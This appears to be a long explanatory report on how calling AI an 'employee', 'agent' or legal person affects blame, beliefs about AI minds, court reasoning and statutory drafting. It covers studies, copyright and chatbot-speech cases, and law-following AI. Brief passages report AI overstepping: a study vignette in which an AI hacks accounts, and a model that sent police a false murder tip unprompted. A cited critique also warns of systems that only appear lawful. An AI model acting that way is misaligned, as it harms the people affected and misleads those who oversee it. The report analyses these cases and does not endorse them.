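People blamed the AI more than the user in one set of stories and shifted blame from the AI to the employee in another. The two findings are compatible because Carro and Lagnado's readers knew that the AI had chosen to hack the accounts, while Nyilasy and colleagues' readers had to guess who had gone wrong and seem to have assumed that a human was in charge. A role word might matter more when readers have few facts, as in the second case, though none of these experiments tested that directly.

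The results also depend on which parties the question includes. Nyilasy and colleagues asked people to divide responsibility between the employee and the partner, so any responsibility taken from the AI went to the employee. Nobody could assign it to the bank or the company that made the AI. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had neglected safety testing, people blamed the user less and the AI about as much as before.

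Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, asked 180 people to read about cases based on real incidents, such as software that put high-status people first in line for COVID-19 vaccines. They then divided responsibility among four parties. On average, they assigned 40% to the programmer, 35% to the company, 17% to the government and 8% to the AI.

An AI that gets 74 points of blame on its own scale might therefore get very little when people must take that blame away from someone else. A lawsuit is more like Joo's question, except that software can't be a defendant. The experiments most relevant to the worry that role words will shield companies are those that let participants blame a company. In those, participants usually assign more responsibility to the company or its programmers than to the AI.

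### Blame without a mind

People might blame software more because they think it has a mind, and a role word might encourage that belief. Joo found some support for this, as participants who thought the AI had more of a mind held it more responsible and the company less. This is only a correlation, so Joo also ran experiments. One, with 163 people, introduced the vaccine software to some readers as a tall 30-year-old man called Tay who liked coffee and *Star Wars*. Joo concludes from the experiments that perceiving a mind in AI increases the blame it gets. However, a biography like Tay's is much more elaborate than a role word, and legislators are unlikely to write one.

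Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing role words in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*. They showed people videos of up to five minutes that presented chatbots as machines, tools or companions, while another group watched no video. All 470 participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, how much chatbots had each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or remembering things.

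People who saw the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. Their ratings were higher for thinking and emotion, while ratings for bodily states such as tiredness stayed close to the bottom of the scale. The difference remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video had mentioned. A second study of 604 people, nine months later, found the same pattern. The video argued for several minutes that chatbots could be social partners, which is a much stronger influence than a noun in a headline. Even so, most people who saw it doubted that chatbots had much of a mind.

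People who watched the "tool" video trusted chatbots' answers more than people who watched the companion video (4.77 versus 4.31 out of seven). Human-like language also doesn't reliably increase trust. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024), 954 people read about invented products and were, overall, no more likely to trust the ones with human-like descriptions. So if a company starts calling its product a tool instead of an agent, customers might check the product's answers less.

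Dawtry and Callan measured belief in feelings separately from belief in agency. The label "autonomous robot" raised blame and perceived agency, but participants rated the capacity for emotion and sensation near zero for robots and machines alike. People can apparently blame a robot a little more without thinking that it feels anything. So even if role words shift some blame onto software, that doesn't mean they lead people to think it can be wronged.

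## Does an official role change beliefs more than a word does?

A role word in a short invented story has little authority. People might take a title more seriously if an institution has adopted it, as when legislators make software a vehicle's operator or a company adds an AI system to its organisation chart.

The closest test comes from offices. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance. About 31% said their leaders described AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their company listed AI agents on its organizational charts. One executive described an agent that had a job description and performance targets.

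Here "employee" is a title the company gives the agent, not a legal role. The agent has no employment contract, and the title doesn't change who is liable for its mistakes, but it can change what managers do. Wiles and colleagues imagine an agent in a finance department that matches invoices to orders and prepares them for payment, but can't release money until a human manager approves. If the manager checks less carefully because an "employee" did the work, that approval is a weaker safeguard.

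### The same documents from a tool, an AI employee or a person

In the experiment, managers had 20 minutes to review up to five job descriptions or budget documents containing planted errors. One group read that they had used an AI tool to draft the documents, a second that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them, and a third that the drafts came from Alex, a human employee. The documents were the same for every group. Wiles and colleagues analysed the answers of 813 managers.

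Across all managers, the label had no statistically significant effect on any main outcome. But managers whose companies listed AI agents on their charts reacted differently to ALEX-3 than to the tool.

| | AI on the chart: result for "AI tool" | AI on the chart: change for "AI employee" | No AI on the chart: result for "AI tool" | No AI on the chart: change for "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
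| Review accuracy (0 to 100) | 44 | −7 | 49 | +1.5 |
| Asked for a second reviewer | 50% | +22 points | 45% | −3 points |
| Accountability managers gave themselves | 51% | −9 points | 62% | +0.5 points |
| Accountability managers gave the AI | 19% | +8 points | 12% | +2 points |

Accuracy combines the share of errors a manager caught with the share of her flags that were correct. A fall from 44 to 37 is a drop of about 16%. For the second row, nearly everyone wanted another reviewer when asking carried no penalty, so the researchers rewarded managers who asked after catching fewer than half the errors and penalised those who asked after catching more.

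The managers asked for more checks on ALEX-3's work, so they don't seem to have trusted it more. Wiles told HCAMag, in *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, that people who make a mistake in a spreadsheet blame themselves, but might start blaming the spreadsheet if they called it Steve. On this account, the managers saw the errors as somebody else's responsibility.

Managers at these companies had some reason to ask for help, though. They caught only 37% of the errors even when the drafts came from a tool, so most of them probably needed a second reviewer. Their requests also matched their actual performance more often under the "employee" label. But the company would still have to pay somebody else to find the errors they missed.

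### How strong the evidence is

Wiles and colleagues randomly assigned the labels, but not whether a manager's company listed AI agents on its organisation chart. Companies that list them tend to be larger, and the managers who answered from them were less senior and keener on AI. The researchers found that heavy use of AI, working in technology and working for a large firm did not produce the same pattern, but they don't report this check for seniority. The results suggest how managers at companies that already list AI agents react to the label, but not whether managers elsewhere would start reacting this way if their company listed one.

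The descriptions also differed in more than the word "employee". Managers in the tool group read that they had recently started using the tool and had produced the drafts with it themselves. Those in the AI employee group read that ALEX-3 had been on their team for six months and appeared on the chart. Some may have checked less because they presumed that an assistant would have proved itself after six months. These differences make the experiment a poor test of a single word but a better test of an official role, and most managers still ignored the role.

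If 23% of the 813 managers belonged to the subgroup, it had only about 60 for each label, enough to reliably detect only differences of at least about half a standard deviation. Small studies that find a significant effect tend to exaggerate it. The result for second reviewers is the strongest: if the label worked the same way in both kinds of company, a gap that large would arise by chance in about one in 250 experiments. The figure is about one in 30 for accuracy and one in 13 to 16 for the two accountability results, so the accountability results don't meet the usual threshold of one in 20.

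The trial's public registration, Bedard (2026), *AI Framing and Review Behavior*, lists error detection and requests for review among the outcomes but doesn't mention companies with AI on their charts. The detailed analysis plan isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether the researchers chose this subgroup before seeing the data. If they chose it afterwards, the result is more likely to be a fluke.

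Several summaries leave out the subgroup. In *AI agents are not your “coworkers”*, O'Donnell (2026) reports that people caught 18% fewer errors when an "AI employee" had done the work. Rogelberg (2026), in *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, describes the effect as though it applied to everyone in the AI employee group. The summary of *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* by Kropp, Bedard and colleagues (2026), some of whom ran the study, does the same. An executive who read only these would expect the label to make managers catch fewer errors, whatever the company's organization chart looked like.

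Rogelberg also reports that managers assigned an AI employee worried more about losing their jobs. In the March 2026 version of the paper, the label had no such effect. Managers whose leaders called AI a teammate were more worried, but that is a correlation. HCAMag and Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, do say that the 16% drop appeared only among managers with AI on their charts. According to HCAMag, a version published in July found the same drop in the same subgroup.

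Nyilasy and colleagues found that people hold an employee more responsible when her partner is an AI than when it is a human colleague, and they warn that this pairing can make her the main bearer of responsibility. Their finding need not contradict the shift of accountability towards ALEX-3, because Wiles and colleagues compared two descriptions of an AI. Even in the subgroup, managers given ALEX-3 held themselves more accountable than they held it, at about 42% against 27%.

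Wiles and colleagues did not ask whether ALEX-3 could think or feel. A manager can leave errors to ALEX-3 without believing it has a mind, just as she might leave spelling to a spellchecker.

### Support for rights

In *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights*, Lima, Kim and colleagues (2020) studied something closer to legal status. They asked 1,270 Americans on Mechanical Turk about 11 rights that future AI systems or robots might have, such as owning property, making contracts or having a nationality. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), participants on average opposed ten of the rights, most strongly the right to own property and the right to life, and supported only protection from cruel treatment.

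Participants then spent about a minute and a half reading one of four short sets of cards and answered again. Cards about non-human holders of rights, such as companies and the Whanganui River, raised support by 0.41 points, while cards about how the law had once denied rights to women and slaves raised it by only 0.13. Across all four sets, average support for the right to sue and be sued rose from −0.83 to −0.55. Average opinion did not move from opposition to support on any of the ten rights, but about one in six people who had opposed rights for AI overall came to support them.

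All participants read cards, so part of the change might have come from answering the same questions twice or guessing what the researchers hoped to hear. Lima and colleagues acknowledge that their cards somewhat favoured AI rights. But neither repeated questioning nor guessing easily explains the difference between the sets of cards. Participants seem to have responded to something specific in the examples of companies and rivers.

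Participants learned from the cards that a river can have rights, which is a reason to think that rights don't require a mind. They probably didn't conclude that AI has a mind, since the cards gave them no information about AI. After the cards, support rose most for the rights to make contracts, to sue and to own property, all of which companies have. Someone could sensibly support a robot's right to be sued because she wants its victims to get paid, and still be just as sure that it feels nothing.

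Support for protecting robots from cruelty is harder to interpret. Some supporters may have believed that robots could suffer, while others may have shared Kant's worry about the effect on people. Lima and colleagues asked which rules people would accept but didn't ask for their reasons, so the survey can't separate the two.

### Can the law change ordinary concepts?

The legal scholars Brożek and Jakubiec doubt that official roles for machines would have much effect on people. They argue that legislators could make autonomous machines legally responsible, but that the rule would remain mere "law in books". They say that people must be able to understand a basic institution like responsibility, and that ordinary psychology is not suited to seeing machines as authors of their actions.

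Lenaerts and Waltermann (2024) reply in *Folk Concepts and the Effective Regulation of New Technologies* that ordinary concepts are more flexible than this, and that the law can change them. Some of their historical examples support their reply better than others.

The French civil code of 1804 provided for "civil death". A convict under this penalty lost his property to his heirs as if he had died, and his marriage was dissolved, which made his wife a widow. France abolished the penalty in 1854. Lenaerts and Waltermann take it to show that people can separate being a legal person from being a living human. It is a good counterexample to Brożek and Jakubiec, because the heirs did inherit, although everyone who knew the convict could see that he was alive. But it does not show law changing beliefs, since his wife did not come to think that he was dead.

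Lenaerts and Waltermann's example from Nazi Germany concerns beliefs more directly. In 1933 the film company Ufa cancelled its contract with the director Erik Charell, relying on a clause that covered "illness, death or a similar reason". The courts, including the supreme court, held that being Jewish was a similar reason, because under Nazi ideology full personhood depended on race. Lenaerts and Waltermann argue that legal decisions and public beliefs reinforced each other in this period. The direction of influence is hard to establish, because registrars were already refusing to marry Jews to non-Jews before a statute banned such marriages in September 1935, and propaganda and fear also influenced people. They acknowledge that historians still dispute how far Germans consented and how far the regime coerced them.

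Lenaerts and Waltermann give a Dutch example in which everyday life eventually changed the law. Until 1957, a married woman in the Netherlands needed her husband's permission for most legal transactions beyond ordinary household spending. Women routinely made such transactions without it, and everyone treated them as valid. The example also supports Brożek and Jakubiec, since for decades people mostly ignored a rule that didn't fit how they saw married women.

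Brożek and Jakubiec's argument has two other weaknesses. First, people find it fairly easy to treat machines as authors of their actions, at least in stories such as the one about the AI that hacked bank accounts. Second, some rules work whatever people think. If a statute required a robot to hold a deposit from which courts compensated its victims, a victim could collect the money without believing that the robot was responsible. The argument is more convincing about criminal punishment, which is partly meant to express public condemnation, because people probably wouldn't take seriously a court that sentenced a delivery robot.

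Lenaerts and Waltermann call this an empirical question and don't claim to have settled it. They conclude that lawmakers should consider how a new legal status might affect ordinary concepts, and can't assume that it will have no effect.

### What people believe about companies

Companies were legal persons long before anyone proposed the status for AI, so people's views of them are a clue to how the status affects beliefs over time. Knobe and Prinz (2008), in *Intuitions about Consciousness*, found that people generally thought it natural to say that a company intended or believed something, but odd to say that it felt joy or pain. Rai and Diermeier (2015) argue in *Corporations Are Cyborgs* that people see companies as able to think but not to feel, and therefore get angry when companies do wrong but have little sympathy when others harm them.

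This fits the view that making something a legal person doesn't lead people to believe it has feelings. But it doesn't show that legal personhood leads them to believe it has intentions. People also say that a street gang wants revenge or that a football crowd expects a goal, though neither is a legal person. They probably talk this way because groups of humans act together, and would probably talk this way about companies even if companies had never been legal persons.

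Companies are also an imperfect guide to chatbots because a company doesn't tell people in conversation that it is sad. If a chatbot did, and was also a legal person, someone might take its legal status as confirmation of what it said. Studies of companies can't rule this out.

### An experiment that would test it

None of these experiments gives an AI a legal role and then measures what people believe about its mind. A study could do this by describing the same system, such as a program that manages rental flats, in four ways and randomly assigning each participant one description.

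| | Neutral name | Role word |
|---|---|---|
| No legal effect | Its maker calls it a "management unit" | Its maker calls it a "digital person" |
| Legal effect | A statute makes it a "registered liability unit", which holds a deposit and can be sued | A statute makes it a "legal person", which holds the same deposit and can be sued |

Comparing the rows would show the effect of official status, and comparing the columns would show the effect of the word. If the word had a larger effect in the second row than in the first, that would mean official use makes the word more persuasive.

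Participants would rate the program's ability to plan and reason separately from its ability to feel, since people often think machines can plan and reason but not feel. They would also say whether anyone could wrong the program, and who should pay if it unlawfully evicted a tenant. A factual question about what the statute does would identify participants who had misunderstood it. Researchers could give some participants another version in which legislators explain that their only aim is to get tenants compensated, to see whether a stated reason prevents mistakes.

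The sample would have to be large. To detect a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups four times out of five, at the usual one-in-20 threshold, each group needs about 16/*d*² people. For a fifth of a standard deviation, that is 400 per group. The row and column comparisons each use everyone in the table, so 800 people would be enough for both. Testing whether the word's effect differs between the rows by the same amount would take about four times as many, or 3,200, because that test compares two uncertain differences.

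Participants might ignore an invented statute, just as managers at companies without AI on their organization charts largely ignored the claim that ALEX-3 was on theirs. Researchers could instead show some Floridians the sentence in their state's law that deems an engaged self-driving system to be the vehicle's operator, and compare their answers with those of Floridians who hadn't seen it.

Ohio's bill to declare AI systems nonsentient is another chance to test this. Researchers could ask people in Ohio and Indiana whether AI systems can feel, before and after Ohio's legislators vote. If the bill passed and the share of people who said yes then fell in Ohio but not in Indiana, the law would be a likely cause. Researchers would also have to ask whether people had heard of the law, because many Ohioans wouldn't have.

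## How do human comparisons enter the reasoning of courts and lawmakers?

Judges and legislators also compare AI with people, often without giving it any legal role. A judge may reason that a program learns much as a child does, and then apply a rule made with children in mind.

Legal scholars discussed comparisons between robots and people before chatbots were common. In *How Should the Law Think About Robots?*, the law professor Neil Richards and the roboticist William Smart called it the "android fallacy" to assume that robots are just like people. They worried that lawmakers would mistake a robot's autonomy for free will when it was following a program that people had written. Ryan Calo's *Robots as Legal Metaphors* examined the reverse comparison, in which judges liken people to robots, usually to say that someone followed instructions without using judgment. That description fits many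 current machines poorly.

Jack Balkin argued in *The Path of Robotics Law* that people treat robots as substitutes for living things, but only in some settings and for some purposes. For example, someone might mourn a robot dog and still sell it for parts. If Balkin is right, showing that a robot is like a living thing for one purpose doesn't show that it is for another. In *AI Is Like…*, a review of AI metaphors in policy, Matthijs Maas surveys 55 comparisons, including a brain, a tool and a weapon, and warns that choosing among them without scrutiny can steer regulation.

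### Schoolchildren and language models

Companies train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, on enormous amounts of text, including copyrighted books. American law permits some unlicensed copying as "fair use". Courts weigh four factors, and the two that have mattered most in disputes about AI are the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. The first favours the copier if the use is "transformative", meaning that it serves a new purpose.

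In *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, three authors sued Anthropic for using their books to train its Claude models. They introduced the human comparison themselves, arguing that training a model on a book was like using it to teach a person to read and write, and that they should be able to forbid it. Judge William Alsup accepted the comparison but drew the opposite conclusion. He wrote that it would be unthinkable to charge readers each time they remembered a book or drew on it in their own writing.

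The authors also complained that Claude would lead to a flood of competing books. Alsup assumed that it would, but replied that one could say the same about teaching schoolchildren to write well. In his view, copyright law does not protect authors from that kind of competition.

Two days later Judge Vince Chhabria, of the same court, called this an "inapt analogy" in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), in which 13 authors sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books. His main objection was about scale. Someone who can finish a passable romance novel in a day with a model can publish as many in a year as 365 novelists who each need a year to write one.

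Law professors supporting the authors also used a human comparison, arguing to Chhabria that a model training on a book is like a person reading one. They concluded that Meta's copying had the same purpose as the books and was not transformative. Chhabria replied that a model learns by predicting missing words billions or trillions of times, which is not how people read. He added that Meta had built a tool that anyone could use, whereas a professor who copies a book for a student educates one person.

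In both cases, people on the authors' side used the human comparison to argue against training. The Authors Guild complains that AI companies frequently use it to argue for training, as President Trump did in a July 2025 speech. Dewey noticed that lawyers also used theories of corporate personality to support opposite results.

The table separates the steps of each judge's argument.

| Conclusion | Role of the human comparison | Reason that doesn't need it |
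|---|---|---|
| Alsup: training is transformative | The model is like a reader who wants to write | The model produces new text, and no infringing text reached users |
| Alsup: competing books don't count as harm | Teaching schoolchildren has the same effect | Copyright law doesn't protect authors from competition |
| Alsup: keeping a library of pirated books isn't fair use | None | The copies replaced books that Anthropic could have bought |
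| Chhabria: training is transformative | Rejected | Llama can edit emails and translate, which is not what the books are for |
| Chhabria: a flood of competing books can count as harm | Rejected | It would weaken people's incentive to write |
| Chhabria: Meta wins this case | None | The authors offered no real evidence of lost sales |

Both judges found training highly transformative, even though Chhabria denied that models read as people do. Alsup could therefore have reached this conclusion without comparing models to readers.

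Alsup's conclusion about competition is less secure. Besides the comparison to schoolchildren, he relied on *Sega v. Accolade*, a case about a company that copied a console maker's code to make compatible video games. Chhabria thought that precedent didn't apply, because the games company had not benefited from the creative expression in the code, while models write better after training on well-written books. If Chhabria is right, Alsup's conclusion depends on the comparison to schoolchildren.

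The scale of AI output alone does not defeat the comparison between training a model and teaching children to write. Former schoolchildren wrote nearly all the books that authors have competed with, and nobody minds that. A better objection is that copyright exists to encourage people to write, including those children. A child who reads a library book also makes no copy of it, whereas Anthropic copied each book so many times in training that it said even estimating the number would be impractical. Copyright mainly governs copying, so people's freedom to read does not settle whether companies may copy freely.

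Chhabria's objection also helps both sides. Because millions of people can use a model, he counted its potential to multiply creative work in Meta's favour when he considered the purpose of the copying, but against AI companies when he considered the market. He still ruled for Meta, whose expert had found no effect on the authors' sales shortly after the release of Llama 3. He stressed that the ruling did not make Meta's training lawful in general. Anthropic later settled the claims about pirated books for about $1.5 billion, according to Hogan Lovells' *Bartz et al. v. Anthropic PBC*.

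The two opinions show where each judge relied on a comparison with people, but not whether it changed the result. Alsup may have reached his view of competition on other grounds and added the comparison with schoolchildren to illustrate it. Both companies won on training even though the judges disagreed about the comparison, which suggests that it wasn't decisive. But the plaintiffs had made different arguments, and two cases are too few to show much. Researchers could test this by asking law students or retired judges to decide the same dispute from briefs with and without the comparison.

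### Training after the ROSS ruling

In September 2026 the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit decided a case about an AI legal search system. ROSS Intelligence had built the system to compete with Westlaw, a legal database owned by Thomson Reuters. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in a judgment. A contractor for ROSS wrote about 25,000 memos that paired legal questions with passages from judgments, and based many of the questions on headnotes. ROSS trained its system on the memos.

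Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* that this was "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The judges held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that ROSS's use was not fair, because it had used them for a very similar purpose to compete directly with Westlaw. This reasoning doesn't depend on whether the system learned as a law student does. If the contractor had written the memos to train human researchers for a competing service, Thomson Reuters could have made much the same complaint.

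Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes the decision as the first from a US appeals court on whether AI training can be fair use. It binds federal trial courts in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands, but it does not settle the question for chatbots. Judge Montgomery-Reeves noted that ROSS's system was not generative, since it returned passages from existing judgments and wrote nothing new. Judge Alsup had already declined to apply the trial court's ruling against ROSS for this reason. The California rulings do not bind other courts, so an appeals court still has to decide whether training a generative model is fair use, and whether a flood of competing but non-infringing books counts as harm.

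### Who is speaking when a chatbot replies?

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the human comparison concerned speech. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024 after allegedly becoming attached to a character based on *Game of Thrones* on Character.AI, an app on which people talk to invented characters. Garcia sued Character Technologies, which ran the app, and Google, which had allegedly helped develop the technology. The defendants argued that the First Amendment's protection of speech barred her claims.

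The claim that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output could mean that the chatbot has a right to speak, that the company has a right to publish what its software produces, or that users have a right to read it. Only the first meaning requires the chatbot to be anything like a person, because companies already have speech rights and users are human beings.

Character Technologies invoked its users' rights in defending itself against Garcia's lawsuit. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed this, comparing the company to a beer seller whom the Supreme Court had let assert the rights of young male customers. But she was "not prepared" to hold "at this stage" that the chatbot's output was speech, and she let most of Garcia's claims go ahead. She added in a footnote that the chatbot was not a "person" and so had no protection under the Bill of Rights.

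*Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), a post on law professor Eric Goldman's blog, calls the footnote a straw man because nobody had claimed rights for the chatbot. Goldman thinks the defence invited the confusion by emphasising listeners without making clear who was speaking. This seems right, so the footnote, though true, has no bearing on the company's rights or the users'.

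Garcia also argued that the output wasn't speech because the models have no intentions and are "machines without sentience or cognition", as the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* reports. TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, made a similar argument from the lack of human intent. If models have no intentions, a chatbot probably has no speech rights. The argument is weaker against the company's claim to speech rights, because its staff made choices about how its characters would talk, and weaker still against the users' claim. In 1965 the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive communist propaganda by post from abroad, relying on the recipients' rights rather than the foreign senders'.

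The digital-rights group EFF, which filed a brief in the case, warns that seeing a chatbot as "a thinking, speaking robot" can lead judges to overlook the human choices behind its words. On this view, a human comparison can hurt an AI company as well as help it, because a judge who decides that the chatbot is not a speaker may conclude that nobody was speaking.

Garcia alleged that the app was defective partly because it seemed so human, which led her son to read too much into its replies. She also complained about characters labelled "Psychologist" and "Therapist", though these labels gave them no legal role. Goldman regards the labels as part of the game, but a distressed teenager might not. Garcia's allegations concern how users respond to the software, so experiments on users could test them without settling whether the software has a mind.

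Conway's order is one trial judge's view at an early stage of a case, and no court made a final ruling on any of this. Defendants in federal court have no automatic right to appeal at once when a judge refuses to dismiss a case, as FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains. The parties settled in January 2026, and the company declared bankruptcy that October, according to Dupré (2026) in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*.

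### In defence of comparing

Courts decide new cases largely by asking which old ones they resemble. Until recently, nearly all the old cases about learning, advising or conversing involved people, so judges who refused every human comparison would have to use words such as "tool" and "product" instead. Richards and Smart recommended something like this, arguing that lawmakers should think of robots as tools.

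Words like "tool" can mislead too. People expect a tool to do only what its user makes it do, but one model sent the police a false murder tip without being asked.

Whether a chatbot counts as a "product" is also disputed. Conway treated Character.AI as a product for Garcia's claims about defects in the app, such as missing age checks, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. Goldman argues that "product" should cover only physical goods, and that Conway's distinction is illusory because nobody can describe the defects without describing what the app communicates.

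American courts have treated some printed information as a product, but not all of it. They have classed aeronautical charts as products, so a chart maker could be liable for an error that contributed to a crash. In 1991, an appeals court refused to do the same for a mushroom guide after two readers relied on it, ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. People trusted their lives to both the charts and the guide, but the judges compared charts to a compass and the guide to a book about how to use one. A chatbot that gives medical advice is hard to place in either category, and comparing it with a nurse may be more helpful.

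The nurse comparison works if it is limited to the similarities that matter for the rule in question. Patients rely on what a nurse tells them and may rely on a chatbot in the same way, which is a reason to expect accuracy from both. But suspending the chatbot, as a regulator might suspend a nurse, wouldn't necessarily teach it to be careful. Conway's order contains a version of this principle. According to the law firm Davis+Gilbert, she wrote that her decision depended on how Character.AI resembled other protected media, not whether it did. She compared it with video games, where human designers speak to players through the characters, and was not yet convinced that anyone was speaking to users that way through a chatbot.

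## How can a law assign responsibility without inviting the wrong inferences?

Judges can limit a human comparison to the similarities that matter for the rule they are applying, and legislators can do the same when they write a rule. Suppose a state requires every care home to have attendants on duty at night, and some homes want a monitoring system to count as one. The legislators could address this with a short rule.

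> Version A. An AI monitoring system is an attendant.

They could also write a longer one.

> Version B. An approved monitoring system counts as one attendant toward the minimum number of night attendants, and for no other purpose. The department may approve a system only if the system detected at least 95% of falls in a trial in a working care home. The company that runs the home must carry out an attendant's other duties and is liable if nobody does. This section implies nothing about whether any system is sentient.

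The table applies the inference test to five conclusions that a resident's family might draw.

| Conclusion | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| The home has enough night attendants in law | Supported, as a consequence of the role | Supported, as a consequence of the role |
| The system will notice if she falls | Unsupported, because nobody had to test it | Supported, for falls like those in the trial |
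| The system has a legal duty to help her up | Probably supported, though it has no arms | Unsupported, because the company has the duty |
| The system would be sorry if she were hurt | Unsupported, because this comes from knowing human attendants | Unsupported, for the same reason |
| Someone could wrong the system | Unsupported | Unsupported, and the rule leaves the question open |

The third row matters most because, under version A, the duty to help falls on something that can't help, and the company could argue that it had an attendant on duty. The limiting words don't change the answers in the last two rows, although they may make the mistake less tempting, and they help only people who read them. A family that chooses a home because its brochure advertises "three night attendants" could make every mistake in the table under either version, unless the law also required the brochure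 to state that one of the three is software.

### Five drafting choices

Version B limits the role to a stated purpose, names who is responsible and includes a statement about sentience. Legislators could also list the system's powers and duties one by one, or replace "attendant" with an invented term.

| Choice | What it achieves | Conclusion it blocks | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit the role to stated purposes | Old rules cover the machine without a rewrite | "It's an attendant here, so it's one everywhere" | Other purposes need their own rules, and headlines drop the limit |
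| Name the company or human who answers | Victims know whom to sue | "The machine did it, so nobody pays" | The named party may have no money, or no power to fix the fault |
| List particular powers and duties | A system can hold a deposit, say, and nothing else | "It's a person, so it has a person's rights" | The list is long, and courts must fill its gaps |
| Invent a term | No everyday meaning can mislead | "It's an attendant, so it cares" | Courts have no earlier cases to guide them, and journalists may substitute a familiar word |
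| State that the rule implies nothing about sentience | The question stays open | "The law gives it a role, so it can suffer" | It doesn't help victims, and some readers may take it as a denial |

Naming who is responsible seems to me the most valuable of these, because it works even if the public misunderstands everything else. The UK's driving law does this by making an authorised company responsible for how a car drives itself. California's AB 316 stops defendants from blaming an autonomous AI but doesn't settle which of them should pay.

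Listing powers fits Kurki's view of personhood as a bundle of separate positions. *Examining Batenka's Legal Personhood Framework for Models* quotes the law professor Nadia Batenka, who similarly argues that legal personhood for AI should not be an "on-off binary switch". But the list may grow. Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, points out that law develops by analogy, so lawyers could build a case for AI personhood on the rights companies already have. Adding "and no others" to the list would make that case harder to build, though a later legislature could delete the words.

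### Duties without personhood

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that the law impose duties directly on AI agents, meaning systems that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer, and require developers to design these systems to refuse illegal orders. They call an AI with such duties a "legal actor", partly because "agent" already has several meanings. The law would attribute a legal actor's actions to the AI itself and judge them against its duties. The AI would not need any rights, so it would not have to be a legal person. Young children already have rights with few duties, and O'Keefe and colleagues see no logical obstacle to an entity having duties without rights.

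One objection is that software is a tool, and we blame the stabber, not the knife. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that if a knife could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder, and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so, without excusing the stabber. They think the proposal matters most in government, where immunity rules often protect officials from lawsuits, so it is worth having software that refuses unlawful orders.

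Many offences require knowledge or intent, which AI systems may lack. A court could infer knowledge from the information someone had given the system, or from the reasoning the system wrote out before acting. Alternatively, legislators could define a parallel offence without the mental element and mark it with an asterisk, as in "deceptive business practice*". Readers could then see that the offence differs from the human one, but the asterisk would be lost when the name was spoken.

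A simpler method would be to treat "the AI broke the law" as shorthand for "a human who did this would have broken the law". British officials will judge self-driving cars in roughly this way. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, calls this the fictive approach and expects it to break down as AI systems become less like people. A system might copy itself, talk to hundreds of customers at once and then erase its memory, and jurors would have to decide how the law would treat a human who did that. He adds that giving AI systems real duties would make it easier to grant them rights later, without obliging anyone to do so. He sees this as an advantage, but Hoel and Aguirre, who fear a gradual slide towards humanlike rights, would presumably see it as a danger.

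The main objection is that nobody can yet check whether a system really follows the law. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) argues that developers can't simply write a prohibition into systems trained by deep learning, because these systems aren't code in the usual sense, and that the proposal might reward systems that only appear lawful. The name "law-following" makes this problem worse because it suggests that a system has been tested and found to obey the law. A duty comes with the legal role and isn't evidence of obedience. Drivers have a duty to stop at red lights, for example, but some don't. O'Keefe and colleagues themselves argue that AI agents will not follow the law by default.

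Perfect obedience to the law could also be a problem. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants noted that people resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws. Software that applied every rarely enforced rule could make some laws much harsher than lawmakers intended.

### The same standard for people and machines

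Ryan Abbott, the lawyer who represented Thaler, begins with conduct instead of status. In his 2020 book *The Reasonable Robot*, he proposes "AI legal neutrality", the principle that the law should not discriminate between AI and human behaviour. One of his examples is that an American company stops paying payroll tax on a job when it replaces the worker with a chatbot.

Abbott's argument about accidents concerns incentives. People usually pay for an accident only if they were negligent, whereas manufacturers pay for harm from a defective product even if they were careful. In an invented example, a delivery firm's human drivers cause ten crashes a year costing $100,000 each and are negligent in six, so the firm pays $600,000. Self-driving vans would cause only eight crashes, but if courts blamed defects for all eight, the bill would be $800,000, and the firm would have a reason to keep the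 more dangerous human drivers. Like Widen and Koopman, Abbott would make the manufacturer pay if the van drove worse than a reasonable person would have, but he wants this test to replace the one for defects. If four of the eight crashes failed this test, the bill would be $400,000. The drawback is that the victims of the other four crashes would get nothing, like people injured by a careful human driver.

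Once machines are much safer than people, Abbott would hold human drivers to the machine's standard. A driver who hit a child at night could then be liable because a computer would have stopped in time.

The rule treats the van's conduct like a person's without making the van a legal person or holding it liable. Abbott places companies in "our legal community but not our moral community", and thinks AI, like companies, doesn't morally deserve rights.

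The main objection is that the same act can do different amounts of harm depending on who does it. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that laws written for people may be inadequate for actions that are harmless when a human does them but harmful at an AI system's speed or scale. For example, a patient does nothing wrong by phoning a doctor's surgery at eight to ask for an appointment, but a program that phoned every surgery in the country at eight for a million patients could block the lines for everyone else, even though each call would be reasonable on its own.

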